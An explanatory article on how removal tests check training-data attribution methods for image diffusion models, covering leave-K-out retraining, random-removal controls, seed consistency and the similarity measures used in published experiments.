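# Testing training-data attribution for image diffusion models by removing the attributed images

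## What attribution methods claim and how a removal test checks them

Training-data attribution is the attempt to trace a machine-learning model's output back to the examples that trained it. For an image generator, this means finding which of the thousands or millions of training images are responsible for a particular generated image. This matters to artists who want credit or payment and to engineers who want to find the images behind an unwanted output. An *attribution method* scores every training image for its influence on one generated image, the *target image*. The *removal test* checks those scores by retraining the model without the top-scored images and seeing whether it still makes the same picture.

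### How a diffusion model makes a picture

The test grew up around diffusion models, the family of generators to which Stable Diffusion belongs. Training one consists of damaging pictures and teaching a neural network to undo the damage. The training program takes an image $x$, picks a timestep $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (typically 1,000), and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, an independent random number for every pixel and colour channel:

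$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_1$ is the picture with a little grain on it and $x_T$ is practically pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, receives the noisy image and the timestep and outputs an estimate of the noise. Its error is the denoising loss, which Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, give in its usual simplified form:

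$$\mathcal{L}(x,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

This loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimated noise, averaged over many draws of noise and timestep. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives an encoding $c$ of the caption and learns to use it to infer the image under the noise.

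Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler starts with a fresh $x_T$ of pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image and the sampler subtracts part of it, until a finished image comes out. If there is a prompt, the network receives it at every step, in place of the caption it received during training. Broad features settle well before the end. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) followed one picture of a horse from a model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 photographs. The chance that the finished image would show a horse rose steeply between steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000.

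Some samplers add new random noise during generation, while others are deterministic. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) uses a deterministic sampler in its removal tests. With such a sampler, the starting noise, the prompt and the parameters completely determine the picture. The removal test depends on this, because if the noise and the prompt stay the same, any change in the picture has to come from the parameters.

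The experiments often use two variants. Latent diffusion models run the same process on a compressed encoding of the image instead of its pixels. Models in the EDM formulation estimate the clean image instead of the noise estimated in the formula above. With either variant, one can compute the denoising loss for any image, including one the model has just generated, and a low loss is a rough proxy for a high probability of generating that image.

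### Influence as a counterfactual

*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of training images as influential for a generated image if a model trained from scratch without them can no longer reproduce it. This definition doesn't depend on resemblance. A generated bus may look very like one photograph in the training set, but the model could have generated it without that photograph because it learned the same thing from hundreds of others.

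Some notation makes the claim exact. Let $D = \{z_1, \dots, z_N\}$ be the dataset, each $z_i$ an image together with its caption if it has one. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the whole training procedure, so that $\theta_0 = \mathcal{A}(D)$ is the model trained on everything. The target image $\hat z$ is what this model generates from starting noise $x_T$ and prompt $c$, written $G_{\theta_0}(x_T, c)$. An attribution method assigns a score $\tau(\hat z, z_i)$ to each training image. The *removal budget* $K$ is the number of images to delete, $D_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest-scored ones, and the *leave-K-out model* is

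$$\theta_{-K} = \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_K)$$

Wang and colleagues compare the two models in two ways. One is the distance $d$ between the two pictures that come out of the same noise and prompt:

$$\Delta G = d\big(G_{\theta_0}(x_T,c),\; G_{\theta_{-K}}(x_T,c)\big)$$

The other is the *loss change*, the rise in denoising error on the original target image:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(\hat z, \theta_{-K}) - \mathcal{L}(\hat z, \theta_0)$$

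The definition concerns sets of images, and finding the most influential set directly would mean training one model for every candidate set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which form about 1.25 billion pairs alone. Attribution methods avoid this search by scoring each image separately and taking the top $K$ as the influential set. This assumes that the images with the highest individual scores also have the most influence as a set, which can fail when images are redundant. If the dataset holds two copies of the same photograph, deleting either one may change nothing, while deleting both changes a good deal.

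Even with enough compute, retraining without one image at a time would be a poor way to get the individual scores. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* that a single image usually shifts the result by less than the randomness of training does. Attribution methods therefore estimate the scores instead.

### How the methods arrive at their scores

**Visual similarity.** The methods that need the least compute don't use the diffusion model. They pass the target image and every training image through a pretrained vision network, usually CLIP (trained to match pictures with captions) or DINO (trained on pictures without labels), which turns each image into a list of numbers. Each training image's score is the cosine similarity between its list and the target's. The calculation uses no information about how the model was trained, so a high score is evidence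 of influence only if the training images that most resemble an output are also the ones that influenced it most.

**Gradients and influence functions.** These methods start from the retraining question and replace the retraining with calculus. Suppose the weight of $z_i$ in the training loss goes down very slightly. The best parameters then shift very slightly, and the rate of that shift has a closed formula. Extrapolating until the weight reaches zero gives an estimate of what deletion would do. For any quantity $m$ that one can measure on the target image, such as its loss, the influence-function estimate set out by Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, comes to

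$$m(\hat z, \theta_{-i}) - m(\hat z, \theta_0) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta m(\hat z,\theta_0)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_{-i}$ is the model trained without $z_i$. It is easiest to read from the right. The last gradient is the pull that $z_i$ exerts on the parameters. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, converts that pull into movement: where the loss surface is flat, a small pull moves the parameters a long way. The first gradient converts the movement into a change in $m$.

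The derivation assumes a single best setting of the parameters, which neural networks do not have. The Hessian is also too large to store. For the 100-million-parameter models that Serrà and colleagues train on CIFAR-10, it would have $10^{16}$ entries. Much of the difference between the gradient methods is in what they substitute for $H$ and what they choose as $m$.

- **TRAK**, which began as a method for classifiers, compresses each gradient by random projection, builds a small substitute for $H$ out of the compressed gradients, and averages over several trained models. Georgiev and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models, scoring the training images separately for individual denoising steps.
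- **D-TRAK** keeps this machinery but differentiates something other than the loss, for instance the squared size of the network's output. Zheng and colleagues found by trial that this worked better. They call the choice theoretically unjustified and offer no satisfactory explanation for its success.
- **DAS** (diffusion attribution score) estimates how far the network's noise estimates for the target image would move if $z_i$ were absent. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, object to using the loss because it compares each model with the true noise and never compares the models with each other. If the true value at some pixel is 0 and the two models estimate +0.1 and −0.1, their losses are identical although their outputs differ.
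- **K-FAC influence**, the method of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, stays with the formula above and puts the effort into $H$. It approximates the matrix one network layer at a time, as a product of two much smaller matrices.
- **TID** comes from Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*. Its target is the shift in the model's learned score, the quantity that steers each sampling step. It borrows the layer-by-layer approximation, discards the overall size of the gradients, and exposes the target image and the training images to exactly the same noise.

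DAS and TID estimate squared distances, which have no sign, so they can rank a training image highly whether deleting it would make the target image more or less probable. Loss-based scores distinguish these two cases. The unsigned distance is arguably a better match for a test that measures how much a picture changes.

**Unlearning the target image.** Ko and colleagues propose that a training image's effect on a test image correlates with the reverse effect, which is how the loss on the training image would change if the model trained on the test image. The influence-function formula gives the same number in both directions because $H$ is symmetric. In experiments with classifiers on CIFAR-10, the two effects had a correlation of 0.97 for logistic regression on single images and a rank correlation of 0.88 for a small neural network on groups of images. Measuring the reverse effect takes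 less computation because it requires altering the model once per target image and then measuring the loss on each training image, instead of computing a gradient for every training image.

Three methods for diffusion models build on this swap. Forward-INF, from Ko and colleagues, raises the loss on the target image by plain gradient ascent and identifies the training images whose loss changes with it. AbU (attribution by unlearning), from Wang and colleagues, adds a penalty on changes to parameters that matter for the rest of the dataset, so that the model unlearns the target image without unlearning everything else. In MUCS, Serrà and colleagues continue training on ordinary data while raising the loss on the target image, and stop when that loss approaches the level of an untrained network. They then measure the relative change in loss on each training image, using identical noise before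 and after. They acknowledge that the swap is supported by correlation and does not establish a causal relation from training image to target image.

**Distilled embeddings.** TIDE, also from Liu and colleagues, is a small network trained to reproduce TID's rankings. It condenses the diffusion model's internal activations into an embedding of as few as 768 numbers per image, and attribution is then a similarity search that takes milliseconds. The CLIP and DINO methods also search by similarity, but TIDE's measure of similarity is based on TID's estimates of the effect of deletion. TIDE therefore reproduces TID's mistakes as well, and it works only for the model and dataset it was trained on.

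### The removal test, step by step

Each of these scores is an estimate, and the removal test checks it against an actual retraining. In an invented example, a model is trained on 100,000 captioned photographs and then given the prompt "a red bus beside a canal".

1. Train the full model $\theta_0$ on all 100,000 photographs.
2. Draw starting noise, save it, and generate the target image from that noise and the prompt. Out comes a red bus facing left, with a stone bridge behind it.
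3. Run the attribution method. It returns 100,000 scores for this one picture. Sort them and take the top $K = 1{,}000$, which turn out to be mostly buses, with some canals and a few red lorries.
4. Delete those 1,000 photographs and train the leave-K-out model from scratch on the other 99,000, with the same architecture and settings.
5. Set up the *random-removal control*: go back to the full dataset, delete 1,000 photographs at random, and train another model in the same way.
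6. Give both new models the saved noise and the prompt, and let each generate its picture.
7. Measure how similar each new picture is to the original bus. Measure the loss change on the original too, if wanted.
8. Repeat for more target images and compare the two sets of results.

Suppose the control model produces the same bus with slightly different windows, scoring 0.90 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The leave-K-out model produces a white van on a street, scoring 0.60. The attribution method passes the test for this picture because removing the photographs it picked changed the result more than removing a thousand random ones did. If both models had produced the same bus, the method would have shown no advantage over random selection, even if the photographs it picked looked like the bus.

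The test needs a control because a regenerated picture can change for reasons unrelated to the attributed images. Retraining introduces some variation by itself (*retraining noise*), and a smaller dataset may alter the model in general ways. Retraining after deleting the same number of images at random includes both effects. Removing the attributed images is evidence for the method only to the extent that it changes the picture more than this random deletion does.

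Serrà and colleagues offer an intuition for why deleting the influential images changes the generated image. These images are the target's nearest neighbours in the distribution the model has learned. Deleting them empties the region where the target lay, so the same starting noise leads to a different image.

Step 7 doesn't define "similar". Pixel distance is the simplest measure, but it penalizes an image in which the bus has only moved slightly to the left. Serrà and colleagues use four measures: SSIM for local structure, LPIPS for perceptual similarity, SSCD (built to detect copied images), and CLIP for general content. If a removal turns the red bus blue, one of these scores may barely change while another changes clearly.

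Step 8 summarises the comparison with the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen image regenerated after random removal resembles its original more than one regenerated after attributed removal does. Suppose the regenerations of four target images have similarity scores of 0.93, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.81 after random removal and 0.85, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.55 after attributed removal. The random-removal score is higher in fifteen of the sixteen possible pairings, all except 0.81 against 0.85, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. A method no better than chance would have an AUC of around 0.5.

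Steps 4 and 5 take the most computation. Done strictly, the test needs a new model for every combination of target image and attribution method, which is how Wang and colleagues ran it on about 100,000 captioned photographs. Others retrain less by using *pooled removal*, in which they delete the attributed images of many target images together and retrain once. The test also checks only the top of the ranking, not whether the method ordered the other 99,000 photographs sensibly. The linear datamodeling score, which uses models trained on random subsets of the data, comes closer to measuring that.

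### Where the design came from

Deleting an observation and refitting the model is an old diagnostic in statistics. In linear regression, an exact formula gives the effect on the fitted coefficients without refitting. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) traces the first-order approximation behind influence functions to Cook and Weisberg's 1980 work. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied this approximation to machine-learning models to estimate how a prediction would change without a given training point.

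Research on input features offers a precedent for retraining after removal and comparing the result with random removal. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested methods that mark the pixels an image classifier relies on. They blanked out the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trained new classifiers on the altered images, and measured the loss of accuracy. With 90 percent of the pixels blanked at random, an existing ImageNet classifier fell from about 77 percent accuracy to 0.5 percent, while one trained from scratch on such images still reached about 64 percent. Retraining was therefore necessary, because most of the existing classifier's drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from missing information. After retraining, removing the pixels ranked highest by several popular methods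 reduced accuracy no more than removing random pixels did.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did the same with training examples. They trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and, for each test image, fitted a linear formula that predicts the outcome based on which training images were present. They then used the formula to choose which images to delete to make a classifier get that test image wrong. For about half of the test images they examined, they estimated that 250 deletions or fewer out of 50,000 would be enough. When they retrained without the images chosen for each test image, the classifiers on average got it wrong in over 90 percent of cases. The best competing method needed over 600 deletions to flip the classification of a fifth of the test images, while the fitted formula needed 40. They define the effect of deletion as an average over repeated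 training runs, since runs on identical data can differ.

Zheng and colleagues cite both of these works as precedents for their own deletion experiments on diffusion models. A removal test on a classifier can check whether the model still predicts the correct label, but a generated picture of a bus has no correct version to check against. Georgiev and colleagues instead compare the original picture with the one the retrained model generates from the same random seed. This works because separately trained diffusion models tend to turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image, a tendency known as *seed consistency*.

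## Regenerating from the same noise, and what random removal does

The removal test works only if retraining by itself leaves the generated picture nearly unchanged. Suppose an engineer trains the bus model twice on all 100,000 photographs, changing only the random seed of the training run, and gives both models the saved noise and the prompt. If one model generates the red bus and the other a tram in the snow, then getting a tram after deleting the attributed photographs would be no evidence about those photographs, because retraining alone can produce one.

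Nothing in the training procedure guarantees that separately trained diffusion models will turn the same noise into similar images. Georgiev and colleagues note that two networks that start from different random weights could produce unrelated images, as other kinds of image generator often do. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested two types of generative adversarial network on CIFAR-10 and two types of variational autoencoder on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found no comparable agreement between separate models. A removal test that compares images therefore depends on a consistency between diffusion models that other generators often lack.

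### Evidence that separately trained models agree

Georgiev and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models on CIFAR-10. When different models started from the same random seed, their images were nearly indistinguishable, and the pixel distance between them was far smaller than when the models started from different noise. They saw a similar pattern across several published Stable Diffusion checkpoints, but this is weaker evidence because the 1.x checkpoints belong to one training lineage and aren't independent runs.

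Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity between two models' outputs by generating an image with each model from the same 10,000 starting noises and counting the share of pairs with an SSCD similarity above 0.6. This threshold is strict, because two pictures with a similarity above 0.4 already look very much alike. As a second check, they counted the pairs whose pixel values differ by less than 15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255. The agreement extended to models with different architectures and training procedures. On CIFAR-10, a standard diffusion model, a transformer-based one and a consistency model (a variant that can generate in very few steps) produced nearly the same image from the same noise.

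Their explanation is that, with a deterministic sampler, two models agree if they have learned nearly the same function. One way for this to happen is memorization. If the network is large and the dataset small, the best possible estimate of the clean image behind a noisy $x_t$ is a weighted average of the training images $x_i$:

$$\hat x_0(x_t)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

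A training image gets a large weight if its scaled-down version $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i$ is close to $x_t$. Towards the end of sampling, one weight is usually much larger than the others, and the sampler produces a copy of that training image. The formula depends only on the dataset and the noise schedule, so all networks that fit it well produce the same copies. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that networks trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10 come close to the formula.

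When the dataset is too large to memorize, the networks again generate much the same pictures from the same noise, but these pictures are not in the training data. Zhang and colleagues believe that the networks have all approximated the underlying distribution from which the dataset was sampled. If they are right, networks trained on a different sample from that distribution should generate much the same pictures.

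Experiments with disjoint datasets support this. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained models on non-overlapping sets of face photographs. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) recounts that, with 100,000 images per set, the models generated similar outputs when they started from heavy noise. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same for smaller sets. Its experiments trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each of two sets of 30,000 faces at 32×32 pixels that shared no faces. From the same noise, with a deterministic sampler, the outputs looked alike across both sets and both architectures. Replacing every training image is about as extreme as a random change of data can be, and the fact that the outputs still looked alike complicates any claim that particular images caused them.

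### Where the agreement fails

Zhang and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on increasingly large datasets. Reproducibility was high while the network memorized, fell as memorization broke down, and recovered once the network could generate new images. A removal test on a model between memorizing and generalizing would have a noisy control, and a large deletion could in principle push a model into that range.

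Agreement is also weaker for fine detail. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* describes two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces from the CelebA dataset. Given the same images at many noise levels, the models produced similar outputs when the noise was heavy and different outputs when it was light. They had learned the same broad structure but different local structure, so small differences in texture after a removal are roughly what to expect from retraining alone.

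Agreement between networks also depends on their training sets having similar overall statistics. The random-matrix paper finds that a simple linear model, which uses only the mean and covariance of the training images, accounts for much of the agreement. In its experiments, networks agreed markedly less when the faces were split so that the two training sets differed in mean or variance along one main direction of variation.

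This matters for the control because random deletion leaves the mean and covariance of a large dataset almost unchanged, while deleting a thousand buses chosen by an attribution method could shift them a little. The picture might then change because the dataset is less red overall, regardless of what those particular buses contributed. Such a shift should also disturb pictures of other things. Wang and colleagues looked for these side effects on MS-COCO, their set of 118,287 captioned photographs. Pictures generated from unrelated captions were no further from their originals with up to 4,000 attributed images removed than with 500 removed, so there is no sign of a general disturbance at that budget. This check can't rule out the problem for pooled removal, which deletes much more of the data.

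Finally, if the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the experimenter has to reproduce that noise as well as the starting noise $x_T$. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) compared two models that began from different starting noise. The cosine similarity between their intermediate images rose to nearly 1.0 within the first tenth of the steps when both received the same sequence of injected noise, but stayed near 0 when they received separate sequences. An experimenter who saved only $x_T$ and let the later noise vary would therefore mistake sampling noise for a removal effect. Georgiev and colleagues used a sampler that injects noise, but they regenerated from the same random seed, which reproduces the whole sequence.

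### What happens when images go at random

The random-removal control tests how well the agreement holds under the conditions of an actual test. Wang and colleagues deleted 500, 1,000 or 4,000 random training images, training ten models at each size and deleting a different random set each time. They compared the results with 110 target images. The average squared pixel error between original and regenerated images was 0.041 with 500 or 1,000 images deleted and 0.040 with 4,000. CLIP similarity stayed between 0.78 and 0.79, and the loss change was 0.0035 at all three sizes.

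Deleting eight times as many images produced no more of these changes, so nearly all of the change must come from something common to every retraining rather than from the missing data. Extending the flat line back to zero deletions gives an estimate of the change that retraining on the complete dataset would produce, which is the retraining noise.

The pictures from unrelated captions give a second estimate of the error floor, from a different set of models. These models had attributed images removed from their training data, and the pictures' squared error was also 0.041 at all three budgets.

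The loss change has a floor above zero, probably because the target image is the original model's own output. That model tends to have a low error on the image, and any other model, even one trained on identical data, tends to have a slightly higher error. A difference in training recipe may also raise the floor. Wang and colleagues took their original model from Georgiev and colleagues and retrained the others themselves. They report a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, while the earlier paper gives a starting value of $2\times10^{-4}$ for its MS-COCO models. If the discrepancy is real, it affects the random and the attributed removals equally, which is a good reason to compare them with each other rather than with zero.

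Removing enough random images does eventually change the loss. Wang and colleagues continued the random deletions in steps of 2,000 towards the full dataset, to express each method's effect as an equivalent number of random deletions. The last three rows below show how many random deletions matched the loss change from removing 500 images chosen by each of three methods.

| Images deleted at random | Share of the dataset | Loss change (thousandths) |
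|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.42% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.85% | 3.5 |
| 4,000 | 3.4% | 3.5 |
| 44,300 | 37.5% | 4.8 |
| 55,800 | 47.1% | 5.4 |
| 57,500 | 48.6% | 5.6 |

When more than a third of the data is removed at random, the loss change is 1.3 thousandths above the floor. Random removal is still the right control for an attributed removal of the same size, but at this size it no longer estimates retraining noise alone.

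Serrà and colleagues work in this range. Their example pictures compare an original model with one retrained after randomly deleting 40 percent of the data, and the pairs look very similar. On CIFAR-10, the structural similarity (SSIM) after random removal is mostly between 0.8 and 1. The main experiment deletes 2 percent of the data for each of 20 target images, which is at most 40 percent in total. Random selections overlap, so the expected share is $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33 percent. Liu and colleagues, who follow the same protocol, counted 16,636 deleted images out of 50,000.

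Liu and colleagues also report that random removal lowers the average similarity by about 2 to 3 percent. Serrà and colleagues define this percentage relative to a median similarity, not to a perfect match, so a 3 percent drop doesn't mean that the regenerated pictures are 97 percent identical to the originals.

Retraining produces nearly the same image for the small CIFAR-10 pictures, but that description overstates the similarity for the text-to-image models in the MS-COCO experiment. Their CLIP similarity was 0.79, well short of 1, even with only 500 images missing. The more an image changes from retraining alone, the larger a removal effect has to be to be detectable.

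### What each measure of change registers

The experiments use seven measures of change, and each has its blind spots.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss or exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | Colour values at each position | Exaggerates small shifts and changes of brightness; hardly registers a small object that disappears |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows | Misses meaning; drops when the same texture moves by a few pixels |
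| LPIPS | Activations of a pretrained vision network at matching positions | Depends on what that network learned, usually from photographs much larger than 32×32 |
| SSCD | Descriptors trained to match edited copies of an image | Separates copies from other pictures; less suited to grading how different two non-copies are |
| CLIP similarity | General content | Misses changes of pose, position and detail |
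| FID | Two large collections of images | Misses what happened to any one picture |
| Loss change | Two models' denoising errors on the original picture | Misses whether the regenerated picture looks different |

SSIM has an explicit formula. For a small window at the same place in pictures $x$ and $y$, with mean brightnesses $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

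$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows. If the bus loses its driver and nothing else changes, only a few windows are affected and the average barely moves, although a person might notice at once.

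With text-to-image models, CLIP similarity may stay high even if the composition is entirely new, because both pictures come from the same prompt and probably both show a red bus and a canal. The test could also be circular if the attribution method selects training images by CLIP similarity and the test measures change the same way, which could favour the method. Using several unrelated measures, as Serrà and colleagues do, makes such an advantage easier to spot.

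FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two collections of images by passing them through a pretrained network and comparing the mean and covariance of the resulting features. To use it for a single target image, Georgiev and colleagues stopped generation at step 400 and completed the picture 5,000 times with the original model. They then did the same using the retrained model between steps 400 and 300, and computed the FID between the two collections. They report how much this FID exceeds the FID for models retrained on the full dataset. That baseline measures retraining noise directly, with no images deleted, whereas Wang and colleagues have to infer it from a flat line. But unlike a random-removal control, it doesn't include the general effect of a smaller dataset.

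Loss change is the only one of the seven measures that requires no new picture, so it would still be usable if seed consistency failed, and the choice of sampler doesn't affect it. Wang and colleagues compute it at every fifth timestep for accuracy. But the loss is averaged over noise levels, so it is hard to tell which of them changed. Liu and colleagues argue that a shift in loss does not necessarily reflect a shift in what the model generates. The loss can change a lot while the picture stays the same, and the reverse can also happen.

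### The trained model as a random draw

The distributional view of attribution makes retraining noise part of the definition of the task, instead of treating it as a nuisance as above. Training involves random initial weights, a random order of images and random noise. If $\xi$ stands for all of these, the trained model $\theta=\mathcal{A}(D,\xi)$ is one draw from a distribution of models that the same data could have produced. The picture it generates is therefore also a random draw, even with the starting noise and the prompt fixed. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) define the task as working out how a change in the dataset changes the distribution of outputs over training runs. Averaging over repeated runs, as Ilyas and colleagues do, captures only the mean of that distribution.

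For squared pixel distance, a short calculation separates the removal effect from the noise. Let $X$ be the picture from a model trained on all the data and $Y$ the picture from a model trained without the set $D_K$. Let $\mu$ and $\mu_{-K}$ be the average pictures over many training runs, $V$ and $V_{-K}$ the variances added up over all pixels, and $C$ the covariance between $X$ and $Y$, added up in the same way. Then

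$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert^2=\lVert\mu-\mu_{-K}\rVert^2+V+V_{-K}-2C$$

The first term on the right is the squared shift in the average picture, which the removal test is meant to detect. If the two training runs are independent, $C$ is zero. Deleting a few random images leaves the average picture and the variance almost unchanged, so the expected distance is about $2V$, which is pure retraining noise. Subtracting this from the distance after attributed removal leaves the squared shift, plus any change in the variance. If $2V$ is large, fluctuations between runs can hide a real shift. The other measures don't separate into terms as neatly, which is one reason to compare whole distributions of similarity scores instead of subtracting averages.

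The equation also makes clear what the experimenters' choices accomplish.

Reusing the training seed makes $C$ larger, which lowers the noise. Liu and colleagues retrain each model with the same configuration and random seed as its full-data counterpart, so both runs start from the same initial weights. The runs still diverge, because removing images usually changes which images the network receives at each update. Pairing the runs makes small effects easier to detect, but each comparison then describes the effect of removal for one seed. Liu and colleagues repeat the experiment with six seeds.

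**Deterministic sampling** prevents the sampler from adding to $V$. Serrà and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both generate their pictures in 32 deterministic steps.

**Repeated retraining** doesn't reduce $V$, but it gives a better estimate of the averages. It takes little compute for the control, because a model trained without a random set of images can be reused for every target image. Attributed removal takes much more, because it needs a separate model for each target image and method. Wang and colleagues need around 16 hours on an A100 graphics processor for each model, so they retrain only once per target image and method, then average over the 110 target images. This can establish that a method beats random removal on average, but one retraining isn't enough to distinguish a modest shift in a single picture from chance variation.

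Pooled removal is also limited because pictures from the same retrained model share whatever was peculiar to that training run. Serrà and colleagues regenerate 20 pictures from each retrained model and repeat the procedure six times, which gives 120 pictures, but the 20 from each model aren't independent observations of retraining noise. Liu and colleagues use the same numbers but calculate a separate result for each run and report the spread across the six, which expresses the uncertainty more cautiously.

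## Experiments that retrain a model for each generated image

Training a separate model for each target image avoids this dependence, because each regenerated picture comes from its own training run. It also makes the result easier to interpret. If an experimenter deletes only the 1,000 photographs that an attribution method selected for the red bus, deletions made for other pictures can't have changed the bus. With pooled removal, the bus could also change because the same model was trained without the images selected for a fire engine and a canal boat.

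The published experiments delete anywhere from under 0.2 percent to 20 percent of the training data, and only some include a random-removal control.

### Replacing the model for part of the process

Georgiev and colleagues ran two removal tests, both using their step-by-step TRAK scores. Scores from steps 500 or more apart are nearly uncorrelated. When the model generated a red car on a grey background, a training photograph of a red car on grass had the highest score in the early steps, when the car's shape was forming, and the lowest score later. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the difference in background may explain the reversal. It is unclear whether that photograph belongs on a list of images to delete for the picture as a whole.

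Their main test therefore covers only a short stretch of generation. For each of 50 target images, they took the partly denoised image at step 400, scored the training images for that step, deleted the 200, 500 or 1,000 with the highest scores, and retrained the model. They then used the retrained model only between steps 400 and 300, because a single step has too little effect to measure. This assumes that the scores change only gradually from step to step. They ran the test on models trained on CIFAR-10, where the deletions amount to 0.4, 1 and 2 percent of the data, and on MS-COCO, where they amount to about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 percent.

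At every budget, deleting the images that TRAK ranked highest raised the FID more than deleting the images most similar to the target, by either CLIP or pixel similarity. This is evidence that TRAK's scores contain information about influence beyond resemblance. But the retrained model takes over at step 400, after the original model has already denoised the image for 600 steps. In the horse example, the original model had settled on a horse by about step 500, so the retrained model has little chance of producing a car instead. The FID test therefore mostly measures influence on features that are still undecided at step 400.

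The other test regenerates the whole image. For each of 60 images generated by a CIFAR-10 model, Georgiev and colleagues deleted the training images with the highest scores at step 300, retrained the model, generated again from the same random seed and measured the pixel distance from the original. They conclude that TRAK finds training images with a significant effect on the full generation process. The choice of step 300 is somewhat arbitrary, given how much the scores vary between steps.

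Neither test includes a control in which random images are removed. The comparison with CLIP and pixel similarity is in one respect more demanding than such a control, because visually similar images are more plausible sources than random ones. The whole-picture test also lacks the FID test's full-data baseline, so its distances show which method's deletions had the larger effect but not how much of that effect came from retraining.

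### Deleting a fifth of a small dataset

Zheng and colleagues added the random control. They worked with three datasets of 5,000 images each:

- CIFAR-2, which consists of cars and horses from CIFAR-10
- a sample of CelebA faces at 64×64 pixels
- ArtBench-2, which consists of post-impressionist paintings and Japanese ukiyo-e prints at 256×256 pixels

For each of 60 target images per dataset, they deleted the 1,000 training images ranked highest by TRAK or D-TRAK, retrained the model, and generated again from the same seed. This removed 20 percent of each dataset, a far larger share than in the experiments on CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO.

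Lin and colleagues later used the same design to test DAS on CIFAR-2 and ArtBench-2, again with 60 target images and 1,000 deletions. The table gives the medians from both papers. A larger distance or a lower CLIP similarity means the picture changed more.

| Dataset and measure | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, pixel distance | 5.90 | 8.97 | 10.58 |
| CIFAR-2, CLIP similarity | 0.943 | 0.881 | 0.83 |
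| CelebA, pixel distance | 11.02 | 15.07 | – |
| CelebA, CLIP similarity | 0.942 | 0.896 | – |
| ArtBench-2, distance between encodings | 168.37 | 187.61 | 203.76 |
| ArtBench-2, CLIP similarity | 0.840 | 0.769 | 0.71 |

The distances are comparable only within a row, because the image sizes differ and the ArtBench-2 distances are between compressed encodings. In every row, removing the images picked by D-TRAK changed the generated pictures more than removing those picked by TRAK, and removing those picked by DAS, where it was tested, changed them most.

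The DAS result is a little less certain than it appears in the table, for two reasons. First, Lin and colleagues report the same TRAK and D-TRAK medians as Zheng and colleagues, exactly for distance and after rounding for CLIP similarity. They may have taken these numbers from the earlier paper, in which case the DAS figures come from a separate set of training runs and possibly from different target images. Second, their text swaps the CLIP similarities of the two datasets relative to the earlier paper. The table follows the earlier paper's order.

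Zheng and colleagues present the random-removal results as box plots without stating the medians. They note that, on CIFAR-2 and CelebA, deleting 1,000 random images caused little visible change. In one of their examples, the original picture is a car. The models retrained after random deletion and deletion by TRAK still generate a car, while the model retrained after deletion by D-TRAK generates something like a mixture of a car and a horse.

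This example also shows a problem with deleting so many images. CIFAR-2 has roughly 2,500 images of each class. If D-TRAK's 1,000 images for a car were all cars, deleting them would remove about 40 percent of the cars and reduce their share of the dataset from 50 to about 37.5 percent. A model trained on the remaining images might generate horses in place of some cars, whichever 1,000 cars were missing. A comparison with random deletion can't rule this out, because random deletion removes about 500 images from each class and keeps the classes roughly balanced.

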